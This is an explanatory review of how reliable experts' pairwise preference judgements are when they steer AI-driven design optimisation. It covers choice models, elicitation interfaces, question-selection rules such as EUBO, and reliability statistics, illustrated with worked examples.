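# How reliable experts' pairwise preference judgements are, and whether they can supervise AI when objectives conflict

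## What a pairwise judgement is and how it can supervise an AI

A pairwise judgement is a person's decision about which of two things is better. An engineer makes one when she chooses between two designs for a plant that makes methyl acetate, a solvent. Design A reaches a yield of about 95%. Design B reaches only 91%, but it spends roughly half as much on energy per kilogram of product, and if the plant burns gas to raise its steam, its emissions from energy are roughly half as large too. *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which going from 91% to about 95% nearly doubled the energy cost. A simulator can estimate these figures for both designs, but the figures may not settle which one to build. The engineer can often decide, even when she could not write down a rule that would give the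 same answer.

The engineer compares two *outcomes*. An outcome can be a plant design, a molecule, a treatment plan or a legal memo. Its *attributes* are the ways it can differ from other outcomes that matter to the expert. For the plant, these are yield, cost and emissions. A question that shows two outcomes and asks which is better is a *pairwise comparison*. An AI that searches for good designs on the engineer's behalf needs an objective, and her answers can supply one without her having to spell it out. Any errors in her answers carry over to the AI, so their reliability matters.

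### From answers to an objective

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for experiments that take a long time to run. The procedure builds on Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding good designs in few trials.

1. The AI tries out a first batch of designs, in a simulator or in the world, and records the attributes of each outcome.
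2. The expert sees two outcomes, picks the better one and gets the next pair at once. Some of the outcomes may be hypothetical: a predictive model suggests that they are achievable, but nobody has produced them yet.
3. A program fits a *preference model* to her answers. This is a function that takes the attributes of an outcome and returns its *utility*, a single number for how good the outcome is to the expert, all attributes considered.
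4. The AI looks for designs whose predicted outcomes have high utility and tries out the most promising. Then it returns to step 2 or, if the expert has no more time, carries on with step 4 alone.

At the end the expert looks at the outcomes of all the designs tried so far and chooses one herself.

A few answers in step 3 can guide much of the search. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives an example with three outcomes and two quantities, both of which should be low. The outcomes lie at about (0.2, 0.55), (0.40, 0.37) and (0.8, 0.11). The decision-maker prefers the middle one to both of the others, and the first to the last. From these three answers, the program divides the whole range of the first quantity at 0.3 and 0.6 and ranks the middle section highest. The search can then concentrate on outcomes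 in that section that the decision-maker has never seen. But one wrong answer would have misranked a whole section of the range.

Lin and colleagues tested their loop on problems such as vehicle safety and the design of a car's cab, with 25 comparisons in each of three rounds. The best versions came second only to an optimiser that knew the true utility function from the start. A program made the comparisons in place of a human decision-maker, picking the worse outcome 10% of the time to simulate human error. The result shows that the loop can cope with occasional random errors, but the tests did not examine whether experts' errors follow that pattern.

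### What dominance settles and what it leaves open

A choice between two outcomes needs no expert if one *Pareto-dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every attribute and strictly better on at least one. In the methyl acetate study, an optimiser found operating conditions with a higher yield and a lower energy cost than those from a conventional plan of experiments. Anyone who cares only about yield and energy cost should choose the optimiser's conditions. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no available outcome dominates it, and the *Pareto front* is the set of all such outcomes.

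The Pareto front usually contains many solutions. Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah (2024), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering*, say a process design problem typically has 50 or more Pareto-optimal solutions, of which the company will build one. They also reproduce a comparison of four renewable energy sources for India on ten attributes. Solar is the cheapest to install, wind emits the least greenhouse gas, hydropower is the most mature technology and biomass is the most efficient. Each source is the best on at least one attribute, so dominance cannot eliminate any of them.

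This gets worse as the number of attributes grows, partly because one outcome is less likely to be better on all of them. If each attribute is equally likely to favour either outcome, independently of the others, one outcome dominates the other in half of all pairs with two attributes, but in only one pair in 64 with seven. Real attributes are not independent, but *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency in problems with four or more objectives, where dominance settles fewer and fewer comparisons and the difficulty shifts from generating good candidates to working out which trade-off someone wants.

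An expert who supervises an AI therefore spends her effort on the pairs in which the attributes conflict. We can infer little about how well experts judge these pairs from evidence that they agree on easy ones, where one option is better on every attribute.

### Why the objective is hard to write down

To choose among Pareto-optimal outcomes by formula, someone has to state how much of one attribute is worth a given amount of another. The simplest formula multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds the results. Lin and colleagues note that decision-makers often cannot state the full trade-off.

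Sometimes there are too many attributes to set exchange rates between them. Dubey and colleagues use a data set of 10,000 simulated designs for a plant that makes PET, the plastic used in drinks bottles. Each design has seven attributes: return on investment, global warming, acidification of land, water consumption, fossil depletion, surplus ore and human toxicity. Few engineers could say how many points of return would make up for a given rise in acidification. The exchange rate can also change with the level of an attribute. An engineer may accept a higher energy bill to raise yield from 85% to 91% but refuse the same increase for the next four points. Some attributes are best at an intermediate level; Lin and colleagues mention a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible.

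The right trade-off may also depend on the situation. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the same decision-maker may put cost first in some circumstances and safety or sustainability in others. This worry is plausible, but their study can't show how common such switching is, because they built it into simulated preferences rather than observing it in people.

Experts also have knowledge they cannot put into words. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) describes human expertise as often tacit, so its method asks the expert to compare designs. Other methods would ask her for a probability distribution over where the best design lies.

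A computer can calculate weights from the table of outcomes alone, and Wang and colleagues review several methods for doing so. The entropy method, for instance, gives a high weight to an attribute whose values vary a lot across the alternatives. But an attribute can vary widely without mattering much to anyone. The weights also depend on which alternatives are listed, so removing one changes the weights even if nobody's priorities have changed.

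An AI could also draft the objective for experts to approve. *little m* (2026) reports a survey in which experts chose among three AI systems' formulations of industrial optimisation problems. The most popular system won 58% of the votes for its objective functions. The paper attributes the experts' disagreement about objectives to the ambiguity of turning abstract control goals into mathematics. This may be right, but the vote shares are weak evidence for it, because the same system won only 60% for its lists of decision variables, which should be much less ambiguous.

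### Comparisons instead of scores

If the engineer gives each design a mark out of ten, nothing fixes what a seven means, so the same design may get a seven after a run of poor ones and a five after a run of good ones. In a comparison, each outcome is the reference point for the other. Haltia and colleagues say that people rank candidates more reliably than they attach calibrated numbers to them, but they take this claim from earlier work and do not test it.

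In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert argues that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. If so, an expert can supervise work that she could not have produced.

A single comparison carries at most one bit of information, so the preference model needs many of them. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of asking for opinions with 360 participants, who guided an AI towards better text summaries or photo colours. Pairwise questions took less time per item than single ratings. In the summary task, this was because a pair contains two items but took about as long to judge as one item took to rate. The participants were lay people recruited online, and for most of them the colours of a photo are a matter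 of taste. The paper recommends having people rank several options at once.

### Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model

A person who sees the same pair twice may answer differently, so a model of choice has to turn utilities into probabilities. The psychologist Louis L. Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. It applies to cases like comparing handwriting specimens for excellence. Each specimen produces a reaction in the observer, which Thurstone called the discriminal process, and the reaction to the same specimen varies from one occasion to another. If one specimen seems better than another, the two reactions differ, "at least on this occasion".

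In the simplest version of the model, the reaction to an outcome equals its utility *u* plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ for every outcome. The person picks whichever outcome gets the stronger reaction, and so

P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 comes in because the difference between two independent errors has √2 times the spread of one. The optimisation methods of Lin, Haltia, Dubey and their colleagues all use this formula.

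Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative in 1952. The *Bradley–Terry model* puts a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Suppose that design A has a utility of 1 and design B a utility of 0. Under the logistic model, the expert picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a utility gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3, and it is 50% when the utilities are equal. With suitable scaling, the logistic curve stays within about 0.01 of the normal one, so the choice between the two models is largely a matter of convenience.

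The program starts with the engineer's answers and finds the utilities that make them most probable. If she picks A over B in 73 of 100 repetitions, A's fitted utility is about 1 higher than B's. The program usually fits utility as a function of the attributes, so it can score outcomes she has never seen.

These utilities have no natural zero, because adding 10 to all of them changes no probability. They measure how regularly the expert chooses one outcome over another. If two designs are identical except that one costs a euro less, she will take the cheaper one every time, and a model that fits a separate utility to each design will produce a large gap from a trivial difference. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called his scale's unit "frankly subjective", but added that the law provides formal checks of internal consistency. The Bradley–Terry model allows the same kind of check.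 If the engineer picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap in utility is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and she should pick A over C 88% of the time. If she does so only 60% of the time, no set of utilities fits all three percentages.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, also uses the Bradley–Terry model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a program fits a preference model (called a reward model) to their choices. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert points out that this single score has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else.

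### Noise, inconsistency and drift

Both formulas assume that the utilities are fixed and only the errors vary. Experts can violate this assumption in more than one way, and the remedies differ.

*Noise* is random variation around an unchanged preference, as when the engineer finds two designs almost equally good and picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday. *Drift* is a systematic change as time passes or judgements accumulate, as when she gives emissions more weight after a hundred comparisons than she did at the start. *Inconsistency* is a property of the answers, whatever caused them. She is inconsistent if she gives two different answers to the same question, or if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since no single ranking fits all three preferences.

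Noise alone can produce inconsistency. Comparing three options in pairs gives eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so a person who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle one time in four. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence that somebody's preferences really are circular. Repeating the questions helps against noise because random errors average out. It doesn't help against drift, because an average of early and late answers may describe a preference the engineer never held. Ou and colleagues also point out that people may change their objective partway through a session, while the usual methods assume a fixed one. Lambert lists drift, dependence on framing and occasional cycles among the reasons why the assumptions behind a single utility mostly fail in RLHF.

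### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently the same expert, or different experts, would make the same judgements. For example, a second engineer might see the same fifty pairs as the first and pick the same design in 45 of them. *Validity* is how well the judgements reflect what they are meant to measure. If both engineers chose whichever design had the tidier flow diagram, they could agree on all fifty pairs, but their judgements would be useless for choosing a plant.

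Answers that are not repeatable cannot track anything closely, so poor reliability rules out good validity, but good reliability does not guarantee good validity. Reliability is much easier to measure because it requires only more answers, whereas testing validity requires something to check the answers against. Once the plant is running, its records will show whether the yield is 95%, but not whether the last four percentage points were worth twice the energy cost, which is what the engineer had to judge.

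## How comparisons are collected from experts

The engineer's answer to a pairwise question can depend on what she is shown, how the question is worded and which answers she is allowed to give. The choice of pairs also matters, because a program that chooses them poorly takes up her time and yields little information about her preferences.

### What the expert sees

An expert can judge a description of an outcome or the outcome itself. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018), two traffic experts at the municipality of Amsterdam judged descriptions of simulated ways to regulate traffic in one of the city's busiest areas. Each description summed up the outcome in 11 figures for delays and queues. In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025),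 three operators of a food extruder, which turns a powdery mix into a fibrous meat substitute, compared each fresh sample with the one before.

A description contains only the attributes that someone chose to measure. If the table for the methyl acetate plant leaves out the risk of leaks, no number of comparisons will teach the AI that the engineer cares about leaks. Experts can learn more from the product itself, but someone has to make it first, and it may not last. The operators, for example, had to judge their samples before the samples cooled.

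Another method, used by Haltia and colleagues, is to show the expert two designs and let her imagine the outcomes. The utility function is already known, and the expert says which design she thinks will score higher on it. Unlike her view on a trade-off, her answer is a forecast, so a measurement can prove it wrong.

### The wording of the question

The question "Which is better?" does not specify for whom or in what respect. The extruder operators compared overall quality, although they had several characteristics to keep in mind, such as fibrousness and gumminess. In another experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues, 50 crowd workers chose between job offers on behalf of a fictional person whose priorities they had read about. This gave the researchers a known utility function to check the answers against. But the experiment measured how well people can apply someone else's priorities, which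 may be easier or harder than applying their own.

Small changes in a question's wording can also change the kind of data collected. Ou and colleagues point out that a screen with two options may ask which one is closer to what the user wants, or how far apart the two are. The second question produces a rating of distance, which doesn't show which option the user prefers.

### "Equal", "cannot say" and degrees of preference

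Lin and colleagues' program accepts only two answers. An expert who finds two designs equally good still has to pick one, and the program records a preference she does not have.

Erarslan and colleagues add a third answer, "indifferent". In their model, the operator perceives the difference in utility between two samples with some random error, and she reports a preference only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold γ, called the *just-noticeable difference*. If the utility of the new sample is higher than that of the previous one by d, then

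P(prefers the new sample) = Φ( (d − γ) / (σ√2) )

P(prefers the previous sample) = Φ( (−d − γ) / (σ√2) )

and she answers "indifferent" the rest of the time. With γ = 0 this is Thurstone's formula. Suppose that γ is as large as σ, the spread of her errors. If two samples have the same utility, she calls them a tie 52% of the time and prefers each of them 24% of the time. If the new sample is better by 2γ, she prefers it 76% of the time, reports a tie 22% of the time and picks the worse sample 2% of the time.

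Allowing a third answer, "indifferent", helped in simulations. On one standard test problem, about a fifth of random pairs were too close to choose between. A program that learned the indifference threshold from the answers ranked 90% of random pairs correctly, against 82% for the same program with the threshold fixed at zero. Lin and colleagues' method found better solutions when the simulated expert never answered "indifferent", but it lost this lead once ties made up roughly a tenth of the answers. However, the simulated answers came from the same formula that the program fits, an advantage it may not have with people.

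A single "indifferent" button can also mean either "they are equally good" or "I can't say". Operators often can't choose between two samples because each is poor in a different way. This is closer to "I can't say", but the program will infer that the two utilities are close.

Ou and colleagues let people express the two separately in their experiment on text summaries and photo colours, which they wrote up in 2022 and published in 2026. Thirty people used each of the six interfaces on three news articles, and another 30 used it on three photos:

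- a slider for a single item
- a choice between two items, with ties allowed
- sliders for several items at once
- a ranking of several items without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent", so that the gaps between items count as well

All six had an "I don't know" option. After four rounds of near-random variations, an optimiser chose what to show next. Participants could then stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a maximum of 20 rounds.

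In the summary task, according to the paper's fitted model, people who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could rank items as equal. Many of them probably thought the items were equal but had no way to say so. A researcher who wants to measure how often experts cannot decide should therefore offer both answers.

People also reported more ties when they ranked several items than when they compared two, and they reported the most on the labelled scale. This is partly because a list of four items contains six pairs that could tie. Ranking took longer per round than choosing between two items, but in the summary task it did not take significantly longer per item. People who rated one item at a time went through more rounds before stopping than those who compared two.

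The researchers discarded ties and "I don't know" answers because the optimiser behind the pairwise and ranking interfaces could not represent them, so the experiment does not show whether these answers improve the final result. Fewer than 1% of the participants described themselves as experts in photo colour.

Researchers disagree about whether to ask experts how much better one outcome is than another. Zintgraf and colleagues advise against it, because they think preferences are inherently ordinal and a numerical scale of strength risks misrepresenting them. Ou and colleagues favour the ranking on the labelled scale, and write that it produced higher utility than every other interface in both tasks. Their table supports this for the photos. For the summaries, it shows that the labelled-scale ranking did not differ significantly from the other two rankings and had a lower fitted utility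 than the pairwise choice. Fitted utilities are also an unreliable way to compare the interfaces, because they have no natural zero and each interface gave the model a different kind of data.

### Where the two options appear

Some people may lean towards the option on the left when a choice is close. Suppose the engineer picks the left-hand design 60% of the time when two designs are equally good. If the program always puts its newest design on the left, the fitted Bradley–Terry model will show a utility gap of 0.4 in favour of new designs. If the program picks the side at random, the new design wins half of these pairs on average and the habit only adds noise. Recording the side with each answer also lets an analyst check for the habit later.

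The order of samples can't be randomised for the extruder operators, because the previous sample always comes first. Erarslan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the effects of order and any carry-over from one sample to the next. If operators favoured the newer sample, the bias would accumulate along the chain of comparisons. Each sample would get a small bonus over the one before, so the last of 30 would have 29 bonuses over the first. A model that gives similar settings similar utilities would remove some of this bias, but probably not all.

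### How a program picks the next pair

Sixteen designs make 120 possible pairs, more than an expert will want to judge. Lin and colleagues' loop, *Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration*, uses two models to choose the pairs. One predicts the outcome y = f(x) of a design x, where y is a list of attributes such as yield and energy cost. The other predicts the utility g(y) of that outcome. The program searches for the design with the highest g(f(x)), but f and g are both unknown at the start.

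1. The program tries 16 designs, or 32 if a design has more than five parameters, and fits a *Gaussian process* to the results. For each untried design, this statistical model gives a best guess for every attribute and a margin of error, which is wider for designs unlike any tried so far.
2. It fits a second Gaussian process to the expert's answers so far, which gives a best guess and a margin of error for the utility of any outcome.
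3. It draws one plausible version of f from the outcome model and works out which outcomes the various designs would have if that version were true. Among these outcomes, it finds the pair with the highest *expected utility of the best option*, or EUBO.
4. The expert says which of the two is better, and the program goes back to step 2 with her answer.
5. After 25 answers, it tries a batch of 8 or 16 new designs, updates the outcome model and starts another round of questions. It picks the designs that it expects to improve most on the best outcome so far, allowing for the uncertainty in both models.

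The rule in step 3 is

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[ max{ g(y₁), g(y₂) } ]

where E is the average over everything the utility model still considers possible. For example, suppose the model expects two outcomes to have a utility of 1 each and is fairly sure that they are close, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the difference. The better of the two then has an expected utility of 1.08. Another pair has expected utilities of 1 and 0.8 but a standard deviation of 1, which gives an EUBO of 1.31, so the program asks about this pair. A pair with expected utilities of −1 each and the same standard deviation scores only −0.60. The expert's answer would be even harder to predict, but it would concern outcomes that she is unlikely to want.

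Lin and colleagues define the best question as the one whose answer most raises the expected utility of the outcome the program then recommends, and they derive the rule from this definition. They prove that the pair with the highest EUBO is the best question if the expert never makes a mistake, roughly because the program can always recommend the outcome she has just picked. If her answers contain random errors with spread σ, as in Thurstone's formula, the value of asking about that pair is at most 0.43σ below the value of the best question answered without error. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of error, such as those of an expert who looks at only two of nine attributes.

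The draw in step 3 keeps the questions close to achievable outcomes. When the researchers instead let the program search the full range of every attribute, too many of its questions were about outcomes that no design could produce, and its estimate of the best design got worse.

Alternating between questions and experiments mattered less. Asking all 75 questions in one sitting after the first batch of designs gave results that did not differ significantly from those of three sittings of 25. This helps if the expert is available only once. But the experts were simulated and could not get tired, and a person may judge the 75th pair less carefully than the fifth.

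### Real outcomes only

Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, worry that decision-makers will be disappointed if a hypothetical outcome turns out to be impossible, so they only ask about outcomes already observed. Zintgraf and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018 for showing only achievable outcomes, adding that impossible ones could bias the user's answers and waste questions. With Wang and colleagues' restriction, however, there are few outcomes to compare early on, and perhaps none is near the trade-off that will determine the decision.

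Wang and colleagues also insist that people compare outcomes. A customer can sensibly compare two cars by speed, power and fuel consumption, but may be unable to compare them by their abstract design variables. In their utility model, an improvement in one attribute can never lower utility. This determines how an expert should judge any pair in which one outcome dominates the other, so the program can ask only about real trade-offs. The assumption does not suit an attribute that is best at an intermediate level, such as the stiffness of a material, unless somebody first converts it to the distance from a target. Zintgraf and colleagues get a similar benefit more simply. Their program adds made-up comparisons with an ideal outcome and a worst possible one, and fills in the answers automatically.

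### Counting the cost of making and measuring outcomes

A program can generate figures for experts to compare, but a physical sample has to be made before anyone can judge its texture. Erarslan and colleagues therefore count the time needed to produce an outcome separately from the time needed to judge it. If each takes ten minutes, comparing two new samples takes 30 minutes, while comparing one new sample with the previous one takes 20. Reusing the previous sample therefore yields 15 answers in a five-hour session instead of 10.

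In their simulations, these consecutive comparisons worked best when judging a comparison and producing an outcome took similar resources. When judging took far more, making two new outcomes for each question worked slightly better. When producing took far more, comparing each new outcome with five earlier ones worked better.

Their program picks the settings for the next sample so that the answer should reveal as much as possible about the operator's maximum utility. It therefore avoids pairs that will probably tie and pairs where the answer is obvious.

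The three operators, whose experience varied, each went through 30 rounds, adjusting temperature, water feed and screw speed as the program directed. The settings for the first 15 rounds followed a fixed plan. Each operator answered "indifferent" only two to four times. All three found the final product good enough for the next stage of research. They then made one to four attempts to beat it with their own settings, and preferred none of the results. This is encouraging, but a few attempts at the end of a long session are a weak test, and no operator ran a full search without the program for comparison.

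Haltia and colleagues treat an expert's comparison as a lower-cost substitute for a measurement. At each step, their program estimates how much a comparison or a measurement would raise the expected utility of its recommendation, then chooses the one with the larger gain per unit of cost. In one test, with six design parameters, a measurement cost five times as much as a comparison. The program spent 30% of its budget on comparisons, or about 45 comparisons and 21 measurements. Nearly all of the comparisons came early, accounting for 95% of spending in the first quarter of the budget and 4% in the last, when the recommendation required more precision than a yes-or-no answer could provide.

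The division between comparisons and measurements also depended on their relative cost and on the expert's accuracy. Comparisons got none of the budget when they cost twice as much as measurements, and 41% when measurements cost 20 times as much as comparisons. When the researchers made the simulated expert's errors ten times as large, the share of comparisons in the first quarter fell from 95% to 31%.

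These figures depend on the expert's errors being random. Haltia and colleagues admit that a real expert's mental model may differ from the true process, and that their method treats the difference as noise. If her model is wrong in a consistent way, she will repeat the same mistake across comparisons, and the program will count each repetition as new evidence.

### Ranking against pairwise questions

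An older debate is whether experts should compare two outcomes at a time or keep a ranked list. In the pairwise version that Zintgraf and colleagues tested in 2018, the winner of each comparison stays on the screen and is compared with a new outcome. In the ranking version, the user starts by ranking two outcomes and inserts one more into the list each round. Both versions introduce the same number of outcomes, but only the list puts all of them in order. Users can also rearrange the list if they change their minds, and the program then keeps both the old answer and the new one.

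With simulated users, ranking led to better choices than pairwise questions, but with the 50 crowd workers, all the formats reached similar utility. The workers answered about 15 pairwise questions in a minute, compared with 8 to 10 in the other formats. More of them put ranking first as a tool for making decisions, although they found it took slightly more effort.

The two Amsterdam experts tried both formats on real simulation results. The researchers had tested 256 settings and removed the dominated ones, which left 75. Each expert continued until satisfied with the best outcome so far.

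| | Expert 1 (pairs first) | Expert 2 (ranking first) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |

Both participants preferred ranking and needed fewer questions with it. But each spent longer on whichever format came first, so the times partly reflect practice. With only two participants, there is no way to separate the effect of practice from the effect of the format.

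Both experts ended up with the same outcome after ranking, but with different outcomes after the pairwise questions. So at least one of them made a different final choice in the second format, within about ten minutes. This may be partly because they answered quickly. They took about 8 to 11 seconds per pairwise question, which isn't long for weighing 11 figures on each side, and they may have looked at only a few of them.

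### How many questions, and who answered them

The number of questions in these studies is small enough for a busy expert, but simulated experts gave many of the answers.

| Study | Questions | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 75 pairs | simulated experts |
| Haltia and colleagues | about 45 pairs in the six-parameter test | simulated experts |
| Erarslan and colleagues | 30 rounds | simulated experts and 3 extruder operators |
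| Zintgraf and colleagues | 20–22 pairs or 8–12 rankings | 2 traffic experts, as well as crowd workers and simulated users |
| Ou and colleagues | up to 20 rounds per article or photo | 360 lay people |

Only five of these respondents were practising experts. The 75 questions that are enough for simulated experts may be too few for a person whose priorities shift or whose mistakes follow a pattern.

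The five experts' answers provide little evidence of whether their preferences are consistent, because of how the programs chose the pairs. The experts compared each extruder sample only with the samples just before and after it, and in the pairwise format they compared each new traffic policy only with the current winner. Such answers can't form a cycle unless the program brings back an old outcome, so some ranking would have fit all the answers even if the experts had chosen at random.

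## How reliability is measured

Each measure of an expert's reliability requires its own kind of data, so the questions she answers determine what can be measured. For example, researchers can test whether she repeats her judgements only if she sees the same pair more than once.

| Question | Answers needed | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does one person repeat her answers? | the same pairs, twice | test–retest agreement, Cohen's kappa |
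| Do her answers fit a single ranking? | every pair in a set | Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient |
| Do her answers fit together in strength? | a ratio for every pair | Saaty's consistency ratio |
| Do several people agree on single pairs? | the same pairs from each person | Fleiss' kappa |
| Would new answers give the same pooled ranking? | many answers, usually from many people | split-half and scale separation reliability |

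### Asking the same question twice

*Test–retest agreement* is the share of repeated pairs for which a person gives the same answer both times. If the engineer judges the same 50 pairs in March and April and picks the same design in 40 of them, her agreement is 80%.

Part of this is luck, since someone who tosses a coin for every pair will agree with herself half the time. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for it:

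κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two rounds were independent. p_e is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's share in the first round times its share in the second. If the engineer picks the left-hand design half the time in both rounds, p_e is 0.5, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6.

The same 80% agreement means much less when one answer dominates. Suppose the conventional plant is always on the left and she picks it 90% of the time in both rounds. Then p_e is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11, so she repeats her choices slightly less often than she would by picking left at random 90% of the time. Randomizing which design appears on the left keeps the split between left and right close to even.

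Neither measure detects a habit that is the same in both rounds. If the engineer tends to choose the option on the left and the layout stays the same, the habit raises her agreement with herself. Swapping the sides in the second round exposes the habit. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with eight language models acting as judges in *LLMAdBench*, a benchmark on where chatbots should place advertisements. The most consistent model changed its verdict in 24% of comparisons, and the average was 31%. They did not run the test on their human annotators, but it would work just as well with experts.

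### What repeats imply about a single answer

Suppose the engineer has a preferred outcome in every pair and picks it with probability q, independently each time. Her two answers match if she picks the preferred outcome twice, which has probability q², or slips twice, which has probability (1 − q)². So

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

and, writing a for the agreement and assuming that she is right more often than not,

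q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With 68% agreement, the square root is √0.36 = 0.6 and q is 0.8, so the expert gives the answer she prefers 80% of the time. This is higher than her agreement rate because a slip in just one round breaks a match. If she chooses left and right equally often, kappa is (2q − 1)², which is 0.36 here.

The 68% comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that store personal information about their users. Lay people recruited online compared two responses to a query from their own chat history, one written with access to their stored memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier answers hidden.

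| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| "much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| all | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

The sample of 75 repeats is small. Even if the repeats were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, which puts q between 0.69 and 0.88. They are not independent, because each person supplied seven or eight on average, so one careless participant could shift the total noticeably. The gap between slight and strong preferences is in the direction Thurstone's model predicts, but it is only about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless cited it as their reason for training and testing their preference model on strong preferences alone, which left 291 pairs.

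Participants could also answer "about the same". All 75 first answers were preferences, so a tie on the repeat counted as a disagreement, and the formula for q doesn't allow for ties. This could have lowered the estimate of q a lot. Ties made up 18% of the answers in the main data. If they were as common among the repeats, then people chose the same side in about 83% of the repeats in which they expressed a preference, which would put q at about 0.91.

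The formula also treats all pairs as equally hard. If the engineer is certain about half of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest, she will repeat 75% of her answers. The formula gives a q of 0.85, although her average q across all pairs is 0.75. Her two answers to a pair may also not be independent. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, agreement goes up without her judgement being any better. If her priorities change between the two answers, agreement goes down even though she made no mistake, which is why the time between them matters.

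### Counting circular triads

If the engineer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the cycle is called a *circular triad*. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a coefficient that takes in one answer for every pair in a set and compares the number of circular triads, d, with the largest number possible. For an odd number n of outcomes,

ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − n)

When n is even, n³ − 4n replaces n³ − n. The coefficient is 1 if there are no circular triads and 0 if there are as many as possible.

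Suppose the engineer compares five designs in all ten pairs. A beats the other four, B beats everything except A, and C, D and E each win once. In a triad that is not circular, exactly one design beats the other two, so we can count the cycles from each design's number of wins. A's four wins account for six such triads and B's three wins for another three. Five designs make ten triads, so the remaining one, C, D and E, must be circular. This gives ζ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

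By comparison, someone who tosses a coin for each of the ten pairs will average 0.5 and get a perfect score 12% of the time. The chance level depends on the number of outcomes, and for eight it is 0.3. In *From Top-Right to User-Right*, Bobák, Čmolík and Čadík (2024) asked people to compare maps that placed city names in one of eight positions relative to their dots. The 225 participants had an average coefficient of 0.67, well above chance, but the researchers had already removed people whose answers looked inconsistent.

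The coefficient requires a judgement on every pair, which means 120 answers for 16 designs. It gives every cycle the same weight, whether the three designs are nearly equal or far apart, and it doesn't distinguish a slip from a preference that really is circular. An expert who always picks the cheapest design gets a perfect score of 1, even if she has forgotten about safety.

### Saaty's consistency ratio

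The *analytic hierarchy process*, a decision method developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, asks for more than a choice. The expert states how many times better one outcome is than another, and her ratios go into a table with n rows and columns. If A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, then A should be six times as good as C. Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues (2023), in *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP*, give the formula for Saaty's *consistency index*:

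CI = (λ_max − n) / (n − 1)

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the table. It equals n if all the ratios fit together and is larger if they don't. Saaty divides the index by its average value for tables filled with random ratios, about 0.58 for three outcomes, to get the *consistency ratio*. By convention, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable.

For three outcomes, λ_max is 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of (A over B) × (B over C) / (A over C). If the engineer says that A is three times as good as B and B three times as good as C, but A only twice as good as C, then t is 1.65, λ_max is 3.26 and the consistency ratio is about 0.22. She fails the test, although all her answers fit the ranking A, B, C. If she instead calls A 1.2 times as good as B, B 1.2 times as good as C, and C 1.2 times as good as A, her preferences are circular, but her ratio is only 0.03 and she passes. An analyst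 who cares about the order of the outcomes should count circular triads as well.

### Agreement among several people

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the correction for chance to several people's answers to the same comparisons. It is based on the share of pairs of people who agree. If four engineers pick A and a fifth picks B, six of the ten possible pairs of engineers agree, so the agreement on this comparison is 0.6. The average over all comparisons goes into the same formula as before, with p_e equal to the sum of the squared shares of each answer. If every comparison splits four to one and left and right win equally often, Fleiss' kappa is only (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2, even though every comparison has an 80% majority.

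Kappa does not show which engineers disagreed. If the same engineer is outvoted every time, the other four agree perfectly and she probably has different priorities. If each of the five is outvoted some of the time, they are all making errors. Kappa is 0.2 in both cases, but an AI's developers should respond differently. Collecting more answers helps against random errors, whereas the engineers have to discuss a difference in priorities.

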